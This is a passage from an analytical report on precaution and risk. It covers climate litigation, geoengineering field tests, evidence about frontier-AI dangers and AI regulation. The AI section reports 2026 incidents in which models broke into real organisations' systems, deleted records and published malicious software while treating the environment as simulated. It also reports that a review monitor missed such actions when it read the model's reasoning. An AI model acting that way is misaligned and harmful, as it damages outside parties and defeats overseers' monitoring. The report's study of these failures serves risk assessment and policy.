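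The government also argued that the Netherlands produces only about 0.5% of the world's emissions. The court rejected this argument, saying that each country is responsible for its share and that every reduction helps, since the total amount of carbon dioxide determines the warming. In 2026 the EPA made much the same argument about vehicles.

Precaution could establish a duty to act but not the figure of 25%, which came from the IPCC. In 2007 the IPCC found that developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The Netherlands' share of that cut can't be derived from physics, so the government had a point when it called the number a political choice. The judges answered that governments had repeatedly endorsed the range at climate conferences, and that the Netherlands had itself aimed for 30% until 2011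 and never explained why less would be safe. They also rejected a plan to catch up after 2020, because delay would add to total emissions and raise the risk of crossing a tipping point.

The order applied only to the Dutch state and only until 2020. It let the government choose the measures and set no fine for missing the target. The government closed one coal plant early, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, although the pandemic and a mild winter helped. The country roughly met the target, but it is hard to say how much of the reduction the lawsuit caused.

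### The International Court of Justice

In March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly, in an effort led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court held unanimously on 23 July 2025 that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This duty is part of customary law, so it applies even to states outside the climate treaties.

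This is a duty of due diligence. A state must make its best efforts, using laws, enforcement and the best available science, but it does not have to guarantee a result. It must also control private companies. The court called the standard "stringent" because the threat is serious. The standard varies with a country's means, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one. The judges considered both the probability of harm and its severity, as Judge Wright had done with lead.

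Paragraphs 293 and 294 make precaution part of due diligence. Their wording is close to that of the Rio Declaration, but the consequence is different, because a government that cites scientific uncertainty to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage may be breaking the law. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took a similar view about seabed mining in 2011, holding that a state fails in its duty if it ignores plausible indications of a risk.

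The opinion has two main weaknesses as a guide to action. It sets no percentage target for any country comparable to the Dutch 25%, and its passage on precaution adds little about warming itself, because the judges thought the scientific evidence there was already strong. Precaution could matter more for harms that scientists still dispute, such as the collapse of ocean currents.

The court also cannot enforce any of this. Its advisory opinions are not binding, and it can hear a case between two countries only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A country seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between another country's breach and its own losses. But national judges can cite the opinion, and a court like the Dutch one could turn the opinion's general duty into an order against its own government.

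### Solar geoengineering and the two directions of precaution

Solar geoengineering might itself cause a climate catastrophe, whereas few people think that cutting emissions could. It involves reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most plausibly by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions are evidence that this would cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world was about 0.5°C cooler for a year or so.

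The method could work within a year or two, far faster than emission cuts. But it might change rainfall or damage the ozone layer, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous. If the particles had been offsetting 1°C of warming, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, perhaps two to four times as fast as the planet is warming now.

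People worried about tipping points can therefore cite precaution to support developing geoengineering, while those worried about side effects can cite the same principle to support a ban. Neither argument passes Steel's consistency test if it rests only on the possibility of irreversible harm, because that possibility exists with or without geoengineering.

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Nagoya, Japan, invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. The ETC Group, which had also wanted a moratorium on nanomaterials, campaigned for the decision. The decision exempts small scientific studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and assess the effects beforehand. The wording leaves it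 unclear how far this exemption covers outdoor tests. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States never joined the convention.

#### The cancelled Harvard experiment

Researchers at Harvard University, including Frank Keutsch and David Keith, planned an experiment called SCoPEx. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would release up to 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted. Pinatubo had released sulphur dioxide weighing over seven billion times as much. The team first wanted to fly the equipment without releasing anything, from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having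 released any particles.

Scientists from the University of Washington met similar opposition that year when they began spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study ways of brightening clouds. City officials stopped the work, and the council refused to let it resume even though the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

#### Bans and private ventures

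In 2024 Tennessee banned releases into the atmosphere meant to change the temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. In Florida a violation is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws were worried about "chemtrails", which a conspiracy theory claims are chemicals that aircraft secretly spray on the public. The bans make no exception for small studies like those the Nagoya decision allows. They show that a legislature can restrict a technology quickly when it has little to lose by doing so.

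After a small company, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Baja California in 2022, Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. The company sells "cooling credits" and says that one gram of the gas offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Even if this is right, the customer would have to keep buying credits for centuries, because carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer than the particles the gas forms. A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles, which it hopes to sell to governments.

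#### Whether to allow small field tests

The case for small tests is that some questions are hard to answer in a laboratory. Scientists do not know precisely how particles would clump together in a fresh plume, which affects how much sunlight they reflect and how soon they fall. The direct risk from a few kilograms of chalk is tiny. A test could also show that a method works badly before a government tries it in an emergency. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a research programme that could include limited outdoor experiments, but only where other methods could not provide the information. In 2025 Britain's research agency ARIA began funding a programme that includes a few small outdoor experiments.

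Opponents mostly worry about where the tests would lead. A research programme creates companies and careers that depend on continuing it, and politicians may cut emissions less if they expect a cheap alternative. In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international agreement that would rule out outdoor experiments, patents, deployment and public funding for developing the technology. Surveys give mixed evidence on whether hearing about geoengineering weakens public support for emission cuts, and they are not much help in predicting what governments or oil companies would do.

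Another objection is that small tests cannot answer the most important question, how injecting particles would affect regional rainfall. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that these effects would be lost in natural variation unless someone injected particles on nearly the full scale for many years. This is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the experiment would affect everyone and stopping it would carry its own danger.

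It seems reasonable to permit small tests while forbidding deployment. The tests can answer only some questions about particles, but they add almost no physical risk, and a ban on deployment sacrifices little while nobody is ready to deploy. The political worry is a reason to limit who runs the tests and how large they can get. Public funding, a fixed maximum release and full publication would help, and they matter most for companies like Stardust, which would profit if governments decided to use their particles.

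## What can and cannot be tested about frontier AI

Nobody can find out how geoengineering would change regional rainfall without trying it at nearly full scale. Frontier AI is easier to test before release, because developers can run a finished model millions of times and read everything it writes. These tests show fairly well what a model can do, but they are much worse at showing that the model, or a stronger successor, will never do something disastrous.

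### Three fears

People who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI mostly have three outcomes in mind. A model might help someone make a weapon capable of mass killing, most likely a biological one. It might carry out a cyberattack that disables essential services, or help someone do so. Or people might lose control of AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended.

| Feared outcome | Evidence researchers can get | What they cannot test |
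|---|---|---|
| **Mass-casualty weapon** | Scores on biology questions, and trials of whether novices do better with AI | Whether anyone would go on to make and use a real weapon |
| **Large cyberattack** | Exercises against dummy computers, and real break-ins | The damage from attacking many essential systems at once |
| **Loss of human control** | Behaviour in simulated scenarios, real incidents, and how much AI speeds up AI research | How a system would behave once nobody could stop it |

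The evidence is most direct for cyberattacks, because breaking into a dummy computer takes much the same skill as breaking into a real one. It is least direct for loss of control. In 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models and provides much of the independent evidence, examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

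### Trials with biology novices

The easiest evidence to gather comes from capability evaluations, in which researchers give a model questions or tasks and score the results. On one test of solving problems in virology experiments, the best model of early 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists. But an attacker would be a person using a model, so researchers have also run trials to see how much a model helps people.

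In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

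*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in a real laboratory, with a very different result. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants tried to carry out tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), though the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74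 to 2.62.

The two trials used models of similar age, so the difference probably comes from what the participants had to do. A model can supply the knowledge to answer a question about a failed experiment, but keeping cells alive for weeks also takes practice. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, who ran a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a novice could make a virus.

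The laboratory trial is also less reassuring than its main result suggests. Only nine people finished, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Both trials recruited people with little experience, and someone with laboratory training who lacks only specialist knowledge might gain more. The results also go out of date quickly. The companies had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial, six months after finishing it in August 2025.

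### METR's time horizons

METR tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. It asks skilled people and AI models to attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would have tripled in the six months before Hong and colleagues published, although progress in software may not carry over to biology.

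The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as if it were exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

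Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google.

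This gap is more reassuring for some fears than for others. AI research often involves vague goals and slow feedback, so the shorter horizons are probably a better guide to how soon models could do it alone. The longer horizons may be more accurate for cyberattacks, because an intruder finds out almost immediately whether an attempt has worked and can usually try again.

### The break-ins of 2026

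Some of the most useful evidence about how models behave came from accidents. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability in exercises where the model tries to break into a dummy machine and retrieve hidden text. These tests run without the safeguards used in the public version. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the model was told it had no internet access.

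In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic noticed a batch that its first search had missed. This contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In September Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents, which involved four models and seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
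- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The same thing happened in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then realised that they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, could not, and broke into outside systems.

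In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that the internet they could see was a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

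Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped, but this may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the repeated runs.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had worked together, concealed what they did or pursued goals of their own. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can cause real harm while doing what someone asked, but much weaker evidence about systems that resist control.

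The researchers then built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the exercise used another AI system to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

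Anthropic's pre-release evaluations did not reveal the problem, because nobody had thought to include a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. One of the company's monitoring systems, which uses an AI model to review records after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions when the records included the monitored model's written reasoning, which led it to classify the environment as simulated, and about half when that reasoning was removed. Other monitors, designed to block such actions as they happen, would have caught the behaviour.

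Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, rather than gaining it through a faulty connection, and took unauthorised actions online.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a developer runs a model many times and never sees a dangerous failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, a statistician looks for the *p* at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and so:

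**Highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence = 3 / *n***

This is known as the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would fail about a thousand times daily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming that through test flights alone would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years, so engineers instead calculate the risk from what they know about each part and its backups. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model, because its abilities come from training rather than from a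 design whose parts people understand.

Three million runs would be expensive but possible for short tasks. Making them independent and representative, as the formula requires, is harder. Repeating the same scenario adds little information if the danger depends on the scenario. One of Anthropic's tests of biased reasoning used 12 scenarios, five times each. If a model passed all 60 runs, the formula would give an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate. But if each scenario always produced the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the true failure rate across scenarios could be as high as 22%.

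The break-ins show how much the choice of scenario matters. Six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in. In the simulated exercise designed to resemble the incidents, one model's rate of severely harmful actions was 82%. The two figures measure different things, but an average over mostly harmless situations is clearly a poor guide to a rare situation in which failure is likely.

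The formula also holds only if someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, a clean record of *n* runs puts an upper limit of about 6/*n* on the true rate. If it misses one kind of failure entirely, as the monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning might have, no number of clean runs puts a limit on the rate of that kind.

Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose model is safe, since people can use it in an unlimited number of ways. This is correct if "safe" means certain not to cause a catastrophe. Tests can still reveal a danger, and one bad result may be more informative than thousands of good ones.

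### Today's model and the next one

A clean safety record applies only to the model that produced it. A weak model may pass a test because it cannot do the harmful thing, which gives no information about a stronger model that can. Developers also change the training from one model to the next, and users give more capable models longer tasks and wider access. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

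In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 21%, 22% and 39% of runs. Nobody would have predicted from those figures that the rate would be 82% for Mythos 5 or 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward a model for breaking the rules, were the main reason for some of these differences, but it did not find a definite cause. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to know whether the improvement in the newest models will last.

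An AI evaluation has to be quick as well as accurate. Drug regulators have an easier task because a medicine's molecule stays the same after the trial. For AI, an eight-week laboratory trial could take up more than half of a 3.6-month doubling period before anyone analysed the data. Better evidence about one model may arrive only after its successor has replaced it, which is Collingridge's dilemma over a very short timescale.

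### Surveys and forecasts

Tests cannot give the probability of a catastrophe, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group estimated the chance of this happening specifically because people could not control AI systems, and its median answer was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording evidently influenced the answers.

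It affected the dates even more. The respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2116.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI specialists debated superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the difference. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the specialists about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

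In this report's first example, the possible damage was 100 times the benefit, and expected value favoured restriction if the probability of damage was above about 1%. By that standard, the specialists' estimate of 3% would justify restricting AI, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. If the damage were 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold would fall to 0.01%, far below both estimates, so the severity of the outcome may matter more than which group is right.

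Forecasts of timing can also change quickly. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Five days after METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier. They predict when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about AI progress, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. By November they all thought it likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

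A forecast that moves by a year or more because of a single report cannot have had much evidence behind it, although it is reasonable to revise a forecast when important evidence arrives. Surveys and forecasts are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they do little to establish any particular probability, because the respondents have no record of similar catastrophes to learn from.

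### Modelling the risk

Risk models are meant to break the question into parts that are easier to estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write out each step from a dangerous capability to the eventual harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each outcome. The paper argues that a score on a capability test should be an input to this calculation and does not measure the risk by itself. In one version of the proposal, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance, as Kent had wanted for colliders.

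Suppose, using made-up numbers, that ten people a year try to make a dangerous virus, 1% of them succeed in the laboratory, and 10% of those who succeed go on to cause mass deaths. The expected rate is one catastrophe a century. If AI makes success in the laboratory 1.42 times as likely, which is the pooled estimate of Hong and colleagues, the rate rises to one every 70 years. At the top of their range, 2.62, it rises to one every 38 years. If AI also doubled the number of people who try, each of these rates would double, and no laboratory trial could detect the increase in attempts.

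The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is the lack of evidence for its inputs. I made up three of the four numbers, and a real modeller would have little better evidence for two of them. The steps also depend on one another. Someone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably more capable than average at the later steps, so multiplying average probabilities understates the risk. Fouchier made a similar mistake when he multiplied the effects of safeguards that could fail together. Touzet and colleagues stress such dependencies, but including them requires still more estimates.

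Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise the deeper objection in *Dark Speculation* that a modeller can only give probabilities to events someone has imagined, and no one has imagined many of the possible harms from AI. In Sunstein's terms this is ignorance, which is worse than uncertainty. The paper proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme gave them a scenario in which a radioactive car bomb exploded in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction, and asked them to estimate their losses.

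This seems a good way to lengthen the list, and keeping the teams apart makes it less likely that a vivid story will be given too high a probability. Someone doing this in 2025 might have thought of a hacking exercise with a faulty connection and no permitted solution. But an underwriter has no claims data for an unprecedented event, so the resulting figure is still a judgement, and nobody can tell how much the list leaves out.

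Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, would rely less on probabilities. They note that pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared for it, but its plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They propose choosing a wide variety of AI crises and asking which government powers and skills would help in many of them. In a small pilot, most of the decision rules they tried ranked these capabilities similarly, so a government might be able to start preparing before it agrees on the odds. However, the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and none more than twice. The method is also designed for responding to a crisis, so it gives little help in deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might cause one.

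### Who holds the evidence

The companies that regulators might want to restrict hold much of the best evidence. METR's estimate of 5 November is the clearest example. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, stronger models could arrive faster than anyone can test them. The speed of research inside a company is therefore evidence about the danger.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that, on a scale combining many benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for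 all developers together was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing the details might speed up the process that worries people, much as publishing a virus experiment may help someone repeat it. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

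METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on the company for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions might make companies less willing to give it access again. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

Even so, outside review has changed what the public knows. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator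 implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters as little as the difference between safety margins of 1,006 and 1,000 in the nanosilver case. But the judges in that case could find the problem because the agency had published its figures, whereas only METR and Anthropic could do the calculation here. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full evidence. Officials could then examine it without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, provided they kept it confidential and had the expertise to interpret it.

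## How governments and developers regulate unproven AI risks

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so the mildest AI laws mainly make them share it. Stricter laws require a company to reduce a risk that nobody has yet shown to be real, or to get permission before releasing a model. Some campaigners want governments to ban the most powerful systems. Stricter measures place more of the burden of proof on the developer.

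### Disclosure in California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits of the most powerful models and a way to shut them down (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

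SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
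- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Foreseeable" recalls the American environmental rule of 1986, which excluded pure conjecture. "Material" presumably excludes remote possibilities, but the law sets no probability threshold and does not adjust for severity. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 injuries might reasonably count as immaterial, but the same chance of human extinction should not.

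A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report on risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

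SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no concealment in the four break-ins it disclosed in 2026, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so the law probably did not require the company to report them.

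New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, relies on disclosure instead and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

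California's legislators had similarly dropped independent audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold, originally $100 million, to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. By contrast, the law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 includes yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that disclosure produces evidence for later laws. This approach is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma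 if legislators act on the evidence in time.

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

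### Assessment and mitigation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but must supply the evidence. Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale harm that the most capable models could do to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of victims.

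A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will reach a threshold based on computing power, but computing power is a crude measure of danger. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with about a ninth of the computing power, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those who follow it must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, leave a margin for error in their tests, and do not release a model that exceeds the limit. Kent wanted something similar for colliders, but with someone other than the experimenters assessing the risk.

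| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
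| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at that time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

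The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai).

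*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The EU has much more legal authority than California, but it still needs enough specialists to check those declarations.

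### Approval before release in the United States

The federal government had no comparable statute in 2026 but took the most drastic action of any government. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would let officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government was in practice running a licensing system.

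This came from an administration whose president has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Withdrawing a model for 19 days may have been a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot tell because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework. The European Commission's rules of 2000 would have required officials to assess the evidence, compare the costs of acting and not acting, and explain when they would review the measure.

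*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major AI bills before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
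| **MONITOR Act** (Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

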